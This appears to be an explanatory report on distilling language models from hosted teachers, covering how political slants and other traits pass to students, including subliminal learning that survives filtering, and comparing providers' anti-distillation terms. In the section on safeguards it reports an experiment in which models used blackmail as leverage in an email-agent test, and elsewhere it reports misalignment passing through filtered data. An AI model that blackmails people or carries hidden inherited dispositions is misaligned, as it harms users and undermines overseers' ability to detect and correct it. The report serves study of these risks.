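# Synthetic alignment data from hosted models: provenance, terms of service and responsibility

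## What is synthetic alignment data and who handles it?

Synthetic alignment data is data that one language model produces and a developer uses to teach another model how to behave, including which requests to refuse, how to answer a question about abortion or gun control, when to admit doubt, and whose instructions take priority. It may consist of replies, ratings of replies, or critiques of them. The model that produces the data is called the teacher, the model trained on it is called the student, and training a student on a teacher's outputs is called distillation.

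The teacher is often a hosted model, which runs on the servers of the company that offers it (the provider). Customers use it through a website or an API, a programming interface that lets their software send requests and receive answers. They see the model's outputs but not its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights and run the model, usually under a licence.

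Developers like this material because it costs less than human writing and they can specify what it contains. But a hosted model has dispositions that its provider trained into it, such as tendencies to refuse certain requests, defer to some people over others, or favour a particular political framing. A dataset's embedded values are the dispositions of this kind that a student model acquires by training on it. Most providers' terms also forbid customers from training competing models on the outputs, so the practice raises questions about contracts as well as values.

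### From base model to chatbot

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model processes trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words) of general text and its weights are adjusted to better predict each next token. The resulting base model can continue almost any text but makes a poor assistant. It may well respond to a question with more questions. All later training is called post-training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes its usual order as supervised fine-tuning, then preference tuning, and often reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer.

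In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies prompts with good replies, and training makes each token of those replies more probable. For a prompt x and a reply y, training minimises −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁), which is the pretraining objective applied to different text. A developer who holds the weights of a teacher model can also train the student to match the teacher's full probability distribution over tokens at each position. A hosted model usually returns only text, and van Duijn and colleagues show that the distillation objective then reduces to ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's replies. The training software therefore processes a hosted model's reply the same way as one typed by a person.

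Preference tuning works on comparisons: one prompt, two replies, and a verdict on which reply is better. The older method trains a separate reward model to predict such verdicts and then trains the chatbot to score well with it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and maximises, averaged over all the pairs,

log σ( β log [π(c|x) / π₀(c|x)] − β log [π(r|x) / π₀(r|x)] )

where c is the chosen reply and r the rejected one, π is the probability that the model in training gives to a reply, π₀ is the probability that a frozen earlier copy gives to it, β is a scaling constant, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. In words, the chosen reply should gain probability relative to the rejected one. A judge who only picks winners contributes no text to the data, yet decides which way every pair pushes.

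In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, which Anthropic described in 2022, a model replaces the human judge. The developer writes down principles (Anthropic calls its document a constitution), the model compares the two replies against them, and its choice becomes training data.

Written principles can also guide how a model writes replies. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA's technical report on an open-weight model, describes matching each safety prompt to a response policy and having the generating model reason about the safety guidelines before writing a compliant reply. This produced about 45,000 English samples. NVIDIA then machine-translated samples into six languages, including German and Japanese, discarded the 10 to 15 per cent whose meaning had drifted, and kept about 15,000 per language.

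### One generation run, step by step

The following case is invented, but each step of the work has a counterpart in published practice. Firm A has a hosted model write 50,000 replies to politically and personally sensitive questions and publishes them as a dataset. Firm B trains a chatbot on the dataset. Firm C deploys the chatbot to its customers, and the chatbot turns out to have a marked political slant.

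Firm A begins with questions, called seed prompts. It can take some from logs of real conversations and have a model write the rest. A model given the same request repeatedly tends to return the same few kinds of question, so developers force variety. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), which documents an open post-training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, reports using about 250,000 short descriptions of imaginary people ("A machine learning researcher focused on neural networks") and having OpenAI's GPT-4o write problems to suit them. Choosing the seed prompts involves judgement. If most of A's questions about immigration concern crime, the dataset will present immigration as a crime topic, even if each reply is fair.

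The next part is the system prompt, a standing instruction that A's software sends before every question. It might ask for a neutral tone and forbid voting advice. The reply reflects both A's values and the provider's, because it depends on the instruction and on how the provider trained the model to respond to it. If A later publishes only the questions and replies, nobody who uses the data can separate A's influence from the provider's.

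A script sends the system prompt and a question to the API, stores the response, and repeats this 50,000 times. The exact model version matters for the record because a provider may offer several versions under nearly the same name. Lambert and colleagues noted that they used the 6 August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

A then filters the replies. Lambert and colleagues removed empty replies and those containing information about models or their developers. *Olmo 3* (2025), a later report from the same institute, adds to the list repetitive text, too many Chinese characters and "Chinese political values" in the reasoning. The last item shows that the team expected a teacher model's text to reflect political values. Filtering out developers' names also deletes the plainest evidence of where a reply came from.

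For preference data, A also needs ratings. In the Tülu 3 recipe, four models from a pool answer each prompt, and GPT-4o rates every answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest average becomes the chosen reply, and a random lower-scoring one becomes the rejected reply. Lambert and colleagues tried five judges on the same 10,000 prompts and found that the resulting students had similar benchmark averages, from 56.6 with the open-weight Llama 3.1 70B to 57.3 with GPT-4o. They chose GPT-4o for ease of use, price and speed. Those benchmarks mostly measure skill, so the similar scores are weak evidence that the five judges would have given the students the same opinions.

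Finally, firm B mixes A's replies with other data and trains a model on the result. In a collection the size of Tülu 3's, which had 939,344 prompts for supervised fine-tuning, 50,000 replies would be about five per cent. Even a small share of the data can strongly affect how a model handles one kind of question. When Lambert and colleagues left out their safety data, about 12 per cent of the mix, their smaller model's average safety score fell from 93.1 to 74.7, while most other scores barely moved.

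### History: 2022 to 2024

Self-Instruct, published at the end of 2022, made this routine. The method starts with a small set of human-written tasks and has a language model repeatedly generate new tasks, inputs and answers. In March 2023 a Stanford team applied a simplified version to a hosted OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, and obtained 52,000 examples for less than $500. The team used them to train Alpaca, a student model based on Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, for under $100 more in computing. A university group could now copy much of a commercial assistant's manner for less than $600.

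Vicuna, also from 2023, was trained on existing conversations with ChatGPT that users had posted to a site called ShareGPT, so its developers didn't have to generate new data. They never released the exact dataset, and later projects mostly used a community-built version. UltraFeedback, from the same year, extended the method to preference data. It has 64,000 prompts, each with four model-written responses that another model judged.

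The origins of this early material soon caused problems. Lambert and colleagues judged ShareGPT to be of "questionable legal provenance" (the record of where data came from and what people did to it afterwards) because its users had never agreed to the data's release or use in training. They excluded it, cut the part of UltraFeedback that depended on it, and used WildChat instead. This dealt with the users' consent, but the teachers were still the same provider's models, because WildChat also consists of conversations with ChatGPT.

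### How much post-training data is synthetic now

In the open recipes of 2025 and 2026, models write nearly all the replies. *Olmo 3* lists 2,268,468 supervised fine-tuning examples for the 7-billion-parameter version of its reasoning model. People wrote many of the prompts, but the reasoning and answers come from models, chiefly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, both open-weight models from China. DeepSeek R1 answered the general chat and safety prompts, which account for about 179,000 examples, or eight per cent of the total. The model being trained learns what to refuse and how to talk to people from these examples.

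NVIDIA's data looks similar. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* gives counts for some categories, which total roughly nine million examples. Most are mathematics and code, and the 135,000 safety samples make up about 1.5 per cent. For ordinary chat, NVIDIA took opening prompts from public collections, sampled several replies from the open-weight model GLM-5, and used its own reward model to pick the best. GLM-5 also generated the user's later turns, following hand-written strategies such as challenging an assumption or asking for clarification. NVIDIA describes its post-training data in general as distilled from "strong teacher models and agent systems".

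One recent project has dropped the separate post-training stage. *It's All Training* (2026), from the French company Pleias and several universities, describes models trained from the start on nearly 80 billion tokens of synthetic text, seeded with Wikipedia articles. That text includes behavioural training. A fifth of the questions in its main component call for a refusal, a correction or a hedge, because otherwise the model would learn always to answer. The chain of models behind the data is also longer. A large "frontier LLM" supplied examples for training two smaller models, which then helped write the corpus at scale.

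Most of the teachers in these newer recipes are open-weight models, whereas Tülu 3 relied on the hosted models GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This is weak evidence that hosted teachers are going out of use, because developers who publish their recipes have the most reason to pick teachers whose licences allow it, and companies that publish nothing are not counted. Some open recipes also still use hosted models. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote test cases for Olmo 3's programming data and judged 125,000 of the 260,000 preference pairs that *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) counts in the Olmo 3 pipeline.

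The same paper reports that after the preference stage, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 was more than twice as likely as before to agree sycophantically, siding with users to please them. The hosted judge does not seem to be the main cause, because training on the GPT-judged pairs alone produced less sycophancy than training on another 125,000 pairs whose winners were chosen by a rule of thumb.

### The parties in the chain

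There may be eight parties between the teacher model and the person who talks to the student model, though one organisation often fills several of these roles.

| Party | What it does | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Trains and hosts the teacher, and sets the terms for its use | The company whose model writes the replies |
| Cloud reseller | Sells access to other companies' models on its own platform | The platform, if A buys access through one |
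| Generator | Chooses the prompts, writes the system prompt, runs the calls and filters the results | Firm A |
| Data vendor | Collects or produces data to order | A contractor, if A hires one to write questions |
| Dataset publisher | Releases the data with a licence and a dataset card, the page describing its contents and sources | Firm A again |
| Hosting site | Stores the files and serves them to anyone who asks | A public repository such as Hugging Face |
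| Student's developer | Selects datasets and trains the new model | Firm B |
| Deployer | Puts the model in front of users | Firm C |

The less familiar roles also occur in practice. Microsoft's Azure catalogue lists a model by NVIDIA, which makes Microsoft the reseller and NVIDIA the model's developer. NVIDIA also worked with data vendors on research tasks that each need 50 to 100 web searches, and collected solutions from two other companies' models. For much of Tülu 3, the Allen Institute generated the data, published it and developed the student model.

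A party's options for using a dataset depend on what earlier parties in the chain recorded about it. NVIDIA wanted to use OpenResearcher, a public set of more than 97,000 model-written research sessions, and removed every example whose source material lacked clearance for commercial use, leaving about 21,700. It could do this only because it could identify the sources. If the dataset card had contained no source information, NVIDIA would have had to accept the whole set on trust or not use it.

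Licence conditions can also pass along the chain. NVIDIA used Qwen3 and DeepSeek models to generate a dataset called Nemotron-Pretraining-SFT-v1, which it published under its own agreement. It named the models it had used and passed on their licence conditions. *EngGPT2* (2026), the report on another developer's model trained on this dataset, states that anyone who distributes a model trained on the data takes on requirements from the Qwen and DeepSeek licences. In the invented case, Firm B downloaded a public file and may never have held an account with the provider whose model wrote it. Firm C got its chatbot from B and may not know that the 50,000 replies exist.

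## Do a hosted model's values pass into models trained on its outputs?

Firm C's chatbot has a political slant, which may have come from the hosted model that wrote the 50,000 replies. A teacher model can pass a disposition to its student in two ways. The student may copy things that a careful reader could find in the data, such as refusals, hedges, one party's vocabulary for a disputed subject, or even the teacher's name. The student may also acquire a trait from text that shows no sign of it, which researchers call subliminal learning.

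In experiments, a teacher model's traits pass to a student both through the visible content of its outputs and through subliminal learning, in which the data shows no obvious sign of the trait. Subliminal learning is far stronger when teacher and student started as the same model. A firm that trains on a rival's hosted model usually starts from different weights, so visible content is probably the main route in that case. Even so, some traits have passed between model families in data that researchers had already filtered to remove signs of them, so inspecting the data catches only part of what passes.

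### Visible content

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce a reply's tone along with its facts. If the hosted model opened its replies about abortion with two sentences of disclaimer, firm B's model learns to do the same.

What a model says about its own origin is the simplest case to measure. *Just Ask* (2026) tested 41 models through their public interfaces, and 11 of them (26.8 per cent) named the wrong developer. Five named OpenAI, four DeepSeek and four Anthropic; these add up to more than 11 because some models gave different answers to different prompts. The wrong answers from the Allen Institute's models included both OpenAI and Anthropic, although the institute's published recipes filter out replies that mention models or their makers.

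A student model's use of another model's name is a poor measure of how much else it copied. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) used prompts meant to make models drop their assigned identity, and found several answers in which a model called itself GPT or Claude. Yet Phi-4, a Microsoft model that relies heavily on GPT outputs, did not get the worst score, apparently because its developers had curated the data about its identity. Models also sometimes invent a name, which makes it harder to use these answers as proof of origin.

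*Open Distillation of Hereditary Traits* (Conmy, 2026) tests more directly whether political content passes from teacher to student. The teacher was Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.5-9B, which refuses or repeats state media when asked about subjects such as Tiananmen or the Uyghurs. A judging model found that it actively denied about 44 per cent of the documented facts. The student, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B base model, denied about 1 per cent before this training. Conmy had Qwen answer 20,000 general prompts, drawn from the same mix as Olmo 3's fine-tuning data, and added 660 prompts about China. When Qwen also answered the China prompts, the trained student denied 48 per cent of the facts in a separate set of 90 questions, compared with about 5 per cent when Google's Gemma 3 answered the China prompts honestly instead.

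Roughly three per cent of the training examples determined whether the student repeated the teacher's position. The proportion is much worse for firm B in the invented case, because all 50,000 of firm A's prompts are on sensitive subjects and the hosted model answered every one.

In Conmy's experiment, the student still denied more than 30 per cent of the facts when the data contained none of the 660 China prompts. A classifier found that only 4 of the 20,000 replies touched on sensitive Chinese subjects, and after Conmy removed them the rate was about 35 per cent. This result is harder to explain, because Qwen's answers to ordinary questions were enough to produce the denials.

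### Subliminal learning

Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that data can carry a trait it never mentions. They gave a teacher model a system prompt saying that it loved owls, then asked it to continue lists of numbers. They filtered out every answer that contained anything except numbers in the requested format. They then fine-tuned a second copy of the same model on the remaining lists, without the system prompt, and asked it for its favourite animal in many wordings. According to the summary in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), models trained on the owl-loving teacher's lists chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the baseline. Code and written-out mathematical reasoning carried preferences too.

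Cloud and colleagues also fine-tuned a teacher model to be broadly misaligned, meaning that it behaved harmfully across many unrelated subjects. They had it generate lists of numbers, then removed the numbers with negative associations. Student models trained on the remaining numbers also became misaligned.

The effect did not appear when teacher and student had different base models. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) point out in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that these failures and Cloud and colleagues' theory both suggested that the effect required the two models to start from the same weights.

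### Why the starting weights matter

*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) gives a compact form of the theory. Let θ₀ be the starting weights of both models, written as one list of numbers. Further training changes the teacher's weights to θ₀ + D. Let J be the matrix of the rates at which each output on the training inputs changes with each weight, measured at θ₀. If D is small, the teacher's outputs on those inputs differ from the starting model's by about JD.

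The student is still at θ₀ and takes one small gradient step to close that gap. If η is the learning rate (a positive number), and the loss is the squared difference between the outputs, the step is

s = η JᵀJD

where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns exchanged. The dot product of the step with the teacher's displacement is then

D · s = η |JD|² ≥ 0

Because a squared length can't be negative, the student's step never points away from the teacher's displacement, whatever the training inputs are about. The step points partly towards that displacement unless D makes no difference to the outputs on those inputs.

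If the student starts from different weights than the teacher, it has its own matrix, K, and its step is ηKᵀg, where g is the gap between the two models' outputs. Because g is no longer K times D, the dot product is no longer proportional to a squared length and can have either sign. If the models have different architectures, their weights don't correspond, and the dot product has no meaning.

The argument covers a single small step, while real training takes thousands. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested whether it holds over many steps, using a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They gave the network three spare outputs with no assigned meaning and trained the teacher on digits. The student had the same starting weights as the teacher and was trained only to match its spare outputs on images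 of random noise. The student still classified 55 per cent of real digits correctly, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. The directions of weight change that matched the spare outputs and improved digit recognition were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.0075, but they agreed slightly on 78 per cent of steps. When the researchers removed that slight agreement from every step, accuracy fell to 10 per cent, though the student matched the spare outputs as well as before.

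A positive dot product with D as a whole also doesn't guarantee that any particular trait will transfer. Zhang and Chen trained networks on both digits and clothing, then taught the teacher to confuse trousers with sandals. They trained students with the same starting weights to match the teacher only on digits. A narrow, fully connected network passed on about 41 per cent of the confusion, wider ones less, and convolutional networks almost none. The digits contained very little information about the part of D that concerned clothing.

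In the owl experiment, a prompt changed the teacher's behaviour but not its weights, so D was zero and the argument doesn't directly apply. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that a prompt such as "You love cats" acts much like a steering vector, a fixed quantity added to the model's internal activations, and that the student learns to add a similar vector. When they cancelled the vector inside the teacher but left the prompt in place, the resulting data transmitted almost none of the preference. They also tested 16 animals and found that preferences the vector could not induce directly, such as those for raccoons or giraffes, did not pass to students either.

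This account is consistent with the failures between different models. A steering vector's side effects on number lists depend on how a model arranges its concepts, which differs from model to model. Blank and colleagues report that steering the Allen Institute's OLMo towards a trait made it worse at predicting the number lists that Qwen had produced under the same trait. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) likewise argues that the student can recover the right trait from a pattern only if it shares the internal structure that turned the trait into the pattern.

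### Paraphrases, labels and the LoRA dispute

Gisler and colleagues repeated the experiment with ordinary prose instead of number lists, which are unusual training data for a chatbot. They prompted the teacher, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano, to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences that it had not written, on subjects such as microscopes. A second model scored each paraphrase for faithfulness from 0 to 1, and the researchers kept only those that scored above 0.95 and contained no words related to the animal. Students trained on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than students of a neutral teacher, and eagles 11.1 points more often. The effect was small for elephants and wolves, and not statistically significant for owls.

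The teacher then paraphrased sentences that contradicted its preference, such as one calling dolphins "vicious bullies". Training the student on faithful paraphrases of these sentences still raised its preference for dolphins by 18.1 points. A neutral teacher's paraphrases of the same sentences had no such effect.

This widens the original claim considerably, because prose is what developers buy and publish. A reader who checked these paraphrases for bias would also find either none or bias in the wrong direction. The result doesn't test the condition that teacher and student share weights, since GPT-4.1 nano was both.

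A judge model can pass on a preference even if it writes none of the training text. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had an unbiased Qwen 2.5 7B write five number lists for each prompt. Another copy of the model, told to love cats, picked the lists that this instruction made relatively most and least probable. Preference tuning on those pairs raised the student's preference for cats by about 5.5 points relative to a control, and swapping the winners and losers lowered it by about 7.9. The effect was weak for pandas. The method also needs the judge's exact token probabilities, whereas a hosted judge such as GPT-4o in the Tülu 3 recipe gives its ratings as text. The paper reports only preliminary tests of text ratings. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the finding to numerical scores in reinforcement learning, but its main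 judge is again the student's own base model.

The main challenge to Cloud and colleagues concerned the training method. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, is a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute than training all the weights. It freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to each weight matrix. The correction's rank limits how much it can express. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that transfer was weak at very low ranks, strong in the middle and weak again at high ranks, peaking at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles. Transfer disappeared when they trained all the weights (full fine-tuning). Blank and colleagues also found no transfer with full fine-tuning in three models.

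Developers cannot rely on avoiding LoRA to prevent this transfer. In November, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) showed in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that transfer had peaked at middle ranks because every rank was trained with the same learning rate, and low ranks need a larger one. Once they tuned the rate separately for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and declined as rank increased. With 25,800 number lists from a teacher model that preferred cats, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favourite animal 87 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for a fully fine-tuned student. With 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly. Tang and colleagues independently found transfer from full fine-tuning in a much smaller model.

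The claim that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA therefore looks wrong. LoRA makes it happen with far less data than full fine-tuning, which matters because many commercial fine-tuning services use LoRA. Firm A's 50,000 replies fall between the amount at which full fine-tuning showed no effect and the amount at which it showed a strong one, though thresholds for number lists and favourite animals may not carry over exactly to prose and politics. Feng and colleagues say it remains open which more complex behaviours can pass this way.

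The other finding by Nief and colleagues, that expression of the trait depends on the system prompt, has held up better so far. They trained a student on numbers from a teacher that preferred wolves, with Qwen's default system prompt in place. At rank 32, the student named the wolf in 50.4 per cent of answers when tested with the same prompt and in 12.9 per cent without it. A deployer such as firm C normally writes its own system prompt, which might suppress the trait without anyone noticing it was there. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) also found that students sometimes acquire a preference close to the teacher's instead of the same one, so a test for the exact trait can miss it.

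### Transfer between different models

Later work has also weakened the rule that teacher and student must share a base model. Tang and colleagues used two families of small open models, Pythia and OLMo, which include versions trained on different data or on the same data in a different order. They also retrained Pythia models to get versions that differ only in their starting weights. They trained students on number lists from a teacher with a favourite animal, and counted the preference as transferred if a student gave that animal a higher probability than any control student did.

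| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median rise in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting weights and training data | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Students in the mixed pairs beat the controls more often than chance can explain, so transfer does not strictly require shared weights, though shared weights make the effect much larger. The strongest results between different Pythia models tended to come after training so long that it damaged the student's general language ability, which a commercial developer would not accept. Feng and colleagues also found some transfer between different base models, but call it weak.

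Students that learned from the teacher's full probabilities did much better. In that setting, Tang and colleagues found transfer in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. A customer of a hosted model usually gets only text, so this finding matters more for firms that distil open-weight models.

Preferences have also passed between model families through ordinary prose. Draganov and colleagues told a teacher model to love, for example, the United Kingdom, had it answer everyday instructions and filtered out every answer that referred to the country. Student models from other families trained on the remaining answers still picked up the preference, which the researchers called phantom transfer. But according to Feng and colleagues, follow-up work found that the filtered answers kept subtle traces that model judges, and often people, could identify by reading. Conmy gives the example of London's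 association with rain and with fish and chips. If that is right, phantom transfer comes from visible content that the filter missed.

These findings support the view that a firm training on the outputs of a rival's hosted model should worry first about what the replies contain. The firm can't start from the provider's weights, and without that shared start the measured subliminal effects of text are small. Teacher and student can still start from identical weights, as in the paraphrase experiment, in two situations. First, some providers let customers fine-tune their hosted models, and a customer may do this with the same model's outputs. Second, many open-weight models are available as hosted services, and a firm may buy replies from one, then download the same model and train it on them.

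Conmy's other experiments are the best test of this view, because the teacher and student come from different model families and the data is filtered. In one, the teacher was Google's Gemma 3 27B, which tends to produce despairing text when a user keeps telling it that it is wrong. Gemma answered 20,000 ordinary prompts. Conmy removed every prompt or reply in which a judging model detected any negative emotion, then trained the base version of Qwen3.5-9B on the rest. The student scored 0.68 on a ten-point scale of negative emotion, higher than a control student whose teacher was a Llama model. Filtering with several judges discarded about twice as many replies but lowered the score only to 0.63. The student's replies showed much milder distress than Gemma's, and most of the non-zero scores were low.

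Conmy tested whether the student behaved like Gemma only because it had learned that it was Gemma and was imitating descriptions of Gemma in its training data. After every reply that mentioned Google, Gemma or related names was deleted, the retrained student stopped identifying itself as Gemma but scored just as high for negative emotion. A developer who removes the teacher's name from the data, as several published recipes do, may therefore remove none of the teacher's dispositions.

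These results come from one researcher and a few pairs of models, using LoRA at a high learning rate, but they show that a trait can survive both a change of model family and a filter aimed directly at it. Nobody has yet established why. For the censorship result, Conmy mentions early follow-up work suggesting that general political content may be responsible. If so, the classifier was screening for the wrong subject, and a broader classifier might work. The distress result is harder to explain that way, because the judges were screening for the trait itself, and using several together worked little better than using one.

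Reading a sample of the 50,000 replies is worthwhile for firm B because it will reveal any obvious slant. But a clean sample would not show that the dataset is free of unwanted traits, and firm A could have published it in good faith, which matters when deciding who is to blame. Gisler and colleagues suggest two checks that don't require reading the text: tracking which model produced it and testing that model directly for unwanted traits. The tests have to be thorough. Conmy found that the Chinese model MiniMax-M3 was surprisingly honest about sensitive Chinese subjects in English but far more censored when asked the same questions in Mandarin.

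### Do safeguards survive distillation?

Providers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and a student model might inherit this behavior too. It can certainly inherit the way they refuse. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* describes a model that, given prompts meant to break its identity, declined to play a role and then called itself Claude.

A refusal appears in the data only if somebody asks for something the teacher refuses. A developer who collects answers about mathematics, code and everyday topics therefore gets the teacher's skill with hardly any of its refusals. When Lambert and colleagues left the safety data out of the Tülu 3 training mix, the safety score fell sharply, even though the mix still contained replies from well-safeguarded hosted models. This result is consistent with the explanation above but is indirect evidence, because the experiment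 tested the components of one training recipe and did not compare the student's refusals with its teachers'.

Distillation can also weaken safeguards that the student already had. Conmy used a test scenario from Anthropic in which a model working as an email agent finds evidence of an affair and could use it as leverage. Google's Gemma 4 31B resorts to blackmail almost every time. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, which had already been through chat training, resorted to blackmail in 7 of 150 runs, or 4.7 per cent. After Conmy trained it on Gemma's answers to 20,000 general prompts, that rose to 116 of 450 runs, about 26 per cent. The same procedure with a Qwen base model produced almost no blackmail, so the result depends heavily on the student.

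About four per cent of those 20,000 prompts involved role-play, and deleting them made no difference to the blackmail rate. Keeping the prompts but replacing Gemma's answers with answers from Qwen3.5-9B, which rarely blackmails, cut the rate to 8.7 per cent. In the China experiment, filtering out the sensitive replies also did little, while adding honest answers to 660 relevant questions almost eliminated the false denials. In both cases the student needed examples of the better behaviour. A firm that wants a teacher's safeguards in its own model would probably have to prompt the teacher with dangerous questions and train on the refusals, or write its own safety data.

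## What do providers' terms allow and forbid?

To generate its 50,000 replies, Firm A needs an account, and to open one it must accept the provider's contract. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all include a competing-model clause, which forbids customers from using the service to build rivals to the provider's own models. DeepSeek has no such ban and expressly allows distillation. The American contracts treat a general chatbot the same way but differ on smaller projects, such as classifiers (models that sort text into categories) and research models, and Anthropic's own documents conflict with one another.

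### OpenAI

The OpenAI Services Agreement covers businesses that use the API. Section 3.3(e) forbids them to use output to "develop artificial intelligence models that compete with OpenAI's products and services", except under a "Permitted Exception". Under this exception, customers may train models that mainly classify or organise data, provided they don't distribute the models or sell access to them. They may also use output to fine-tune OpenAI's own models inside OpenAI's services.

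OpenAI's downloadable copy of the agreement dates from May 2025, but the web version is newer. According to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that archives companies' terms, OpenAI updated the agreement on 1 December 2025 with effect from 1 January 2026, and the page still showed the January date when last captured on 21 October. The clause has very likely not changed, because a version for US government customers, marked as approved on 30 April 2026, has the same ban and exception as the May 2025 copy, word for word. OpenAI's earlier *Business Terms* had the same two exceptions in slightly different words.

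A firm that sells a classifier loses the exception, but it breaks the contract only if the classifier competes with something OpenAI offers. A toxicity filter might compete with OpenAI's moderation API. An addendum to the government version requires some customers to moderate content with that API or an alternative.

The agreement doesn't define "compete", and it covers competition with any of OpenAI's products, a range that keeps growing. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, cover code generation, voice, healthcare, financial services and personal agents. A narrow medical assistant looks more like a competitor now that OpenAI sells ChatGPT for Healthcare.

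"Output" is also broad. It covers whatever the service returns, including the 1-to-5 ratings that GPT-4o gave for Tülu 3 as well as written replies. Section 3.3(e) doesn't mention training data, so on a literal reading a customer would also breach it by having the model write test cases or training software for a competing model. OpenAI separately forbids "model extraction or stealing attacks". Although some people call distillation "model extraction", this ban seems to concern attacks on the system's internals and not ordinary training on replies, because the definition goes on to include attempts to discover source code or underlying components.

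Individual ChatGPT users have a different contract. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), in force since 1 January, forbid using output to develop competing models, with no exception for classifiers. They also forbid extracting output automatically. If firm A ran its script through a personal ChatGPT account, it would break these terms regardless of how it later used the replies.

Some customers may have negotiated different terms. An order form overrides the standard text of the Services Agreement if the two conflict. Someone who knows only the public terms therefore can't be sure that a particular company lacked permission.

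### Anthropic

Anthropic spreads its rules over several documents. Section D.4 of its *Commercial Terms of Service*, which ConductAtlas dates to 17 June 2025, bars customers from accessing the service to "build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models". It also bars them from supporting anyone else's attempt to do so.

OpenAI's clause restricts how customers use output, whereas D.4 restricts the purpose for which they access the service. If a firm generated replies for its help desk and decided a year later to train a chatbot on them, it has clearly used output to develop a model. It is much less clear whether it accessed the service in order to build a competitor.

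Anthropic's *Usage Policy* closes that gap. It forbids users to use outputs "to train an AI model" without prior authorization and doesn't limit the ban to competing models, so read literally, it covers even a spam filter. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas. The Commercial Terms make the policy part of the contract, so a customer has to satisfy both. The policy also applies to people who reach Claude through cloud providers and resellers, so firm A can't avoid it by buying access on Amazon's platform.

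Anthropic's help page *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* is less strict than its terms, and less consistent. The company first writes that customers need written permission to train models, but then allows them to train models that don't compete with its own, such as tools for sentiment analysis, content categorisation, summarisation, information extraction, semantic search and anomaly detection. It prohibits training general-purpose chatbots and models for open-ended text generation.

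Anthropic also prohibits using outputs as "training targets", which is hard to reconcile with its list of permitted uses. A training target is the answer a model learns to produce. If a firm trains a classifier on 10,000 comments that Claude has labelled abusive or harmless, the labels are the targets. Claude's summaries are also targets when a firm trains a summarisation tool on them, and that tool generates text as well. Anthropic may mean only models that learn to imitate Claude's replies, but the page doesn't limit the phrase in that way.

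The help page might count as the "prior authorization" that the Usage Policy requires. A customer who trained a content filter because the page said it could would have a reasonable argument. The page probably can't change the contract, because amendments need both parties' signatures, except for updates that Anthropic posts to its terms. A firm with money at stake would be safer getting permission by email.

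Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* make an exception to the training ban for customers who use the company's fine-tuning services, as long as the training is solely for use within those services. The resulting model stays with Anthropic.

OpenAI and Anthropic therefore allow customers to fine-tune a hosted model on its own outputs, the case in which subliminal learning is strongest.

Anthropic, too, has a separate contract for individuals who use Claude's apps. Its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), effective 8 October 2025, also bar competing products, and this ban includes training AI models.

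### Google, xAI and DeepSeek

Google's shorter terms for the Gemini API forbid customers from using its services to develop models that compete with those services, such as the Gemini API and Google AI Studio. This covers a smaller set of products than OpenAI's clause, so it is easier to argue that a specialised model doesn't compete. But Google makes no exception for in-house classifiers, so a customer building one has to rely on that argument. Google also forbids attempts to extract or replicate the underlying models, and training a student model to imitate Gemini closely might count as replication. xAI also bans competing models.

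DeepSeek's 2025 terms of use, by contrast, assign outputs to the user and explicitly allow users to train other models, including by distillation. Firm A could use DeepSeek's hosted model to write all 50,000 replies, and firm B could train a rival chatbot on them, and neither would breach a competing-model clause.

The terms that apply are normally those in force when the customer generated the data. Changes to Anthropic's Commercial Terms don't apply retroactively, and the company gives 30 days' notice of most of them. If a dataset's publisher recorded the teacher model but not the date of generation, users may therefore be unable to tell which terms applied.

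### Owning outputs that one may not freely use

These bans appear alongside clauses that give the outputs to the customer. Under the Services Agreement, the customer owns all output as between the two parties, and OpenAI assigns the customer its rights, "if any", in that output.

"As between" means the clause settles ownership only between OpenAI and its customer. If the model reproduced part of a newspaper article, the newspaper keeps whatever claim it had. "If any" allows that OpenAI may have no rights to give, because it's doubtful how far copyright protects machine-written text. Another customer who sends similar questions may get similar replies and will own those, so ownership isn't exclusive in practice.

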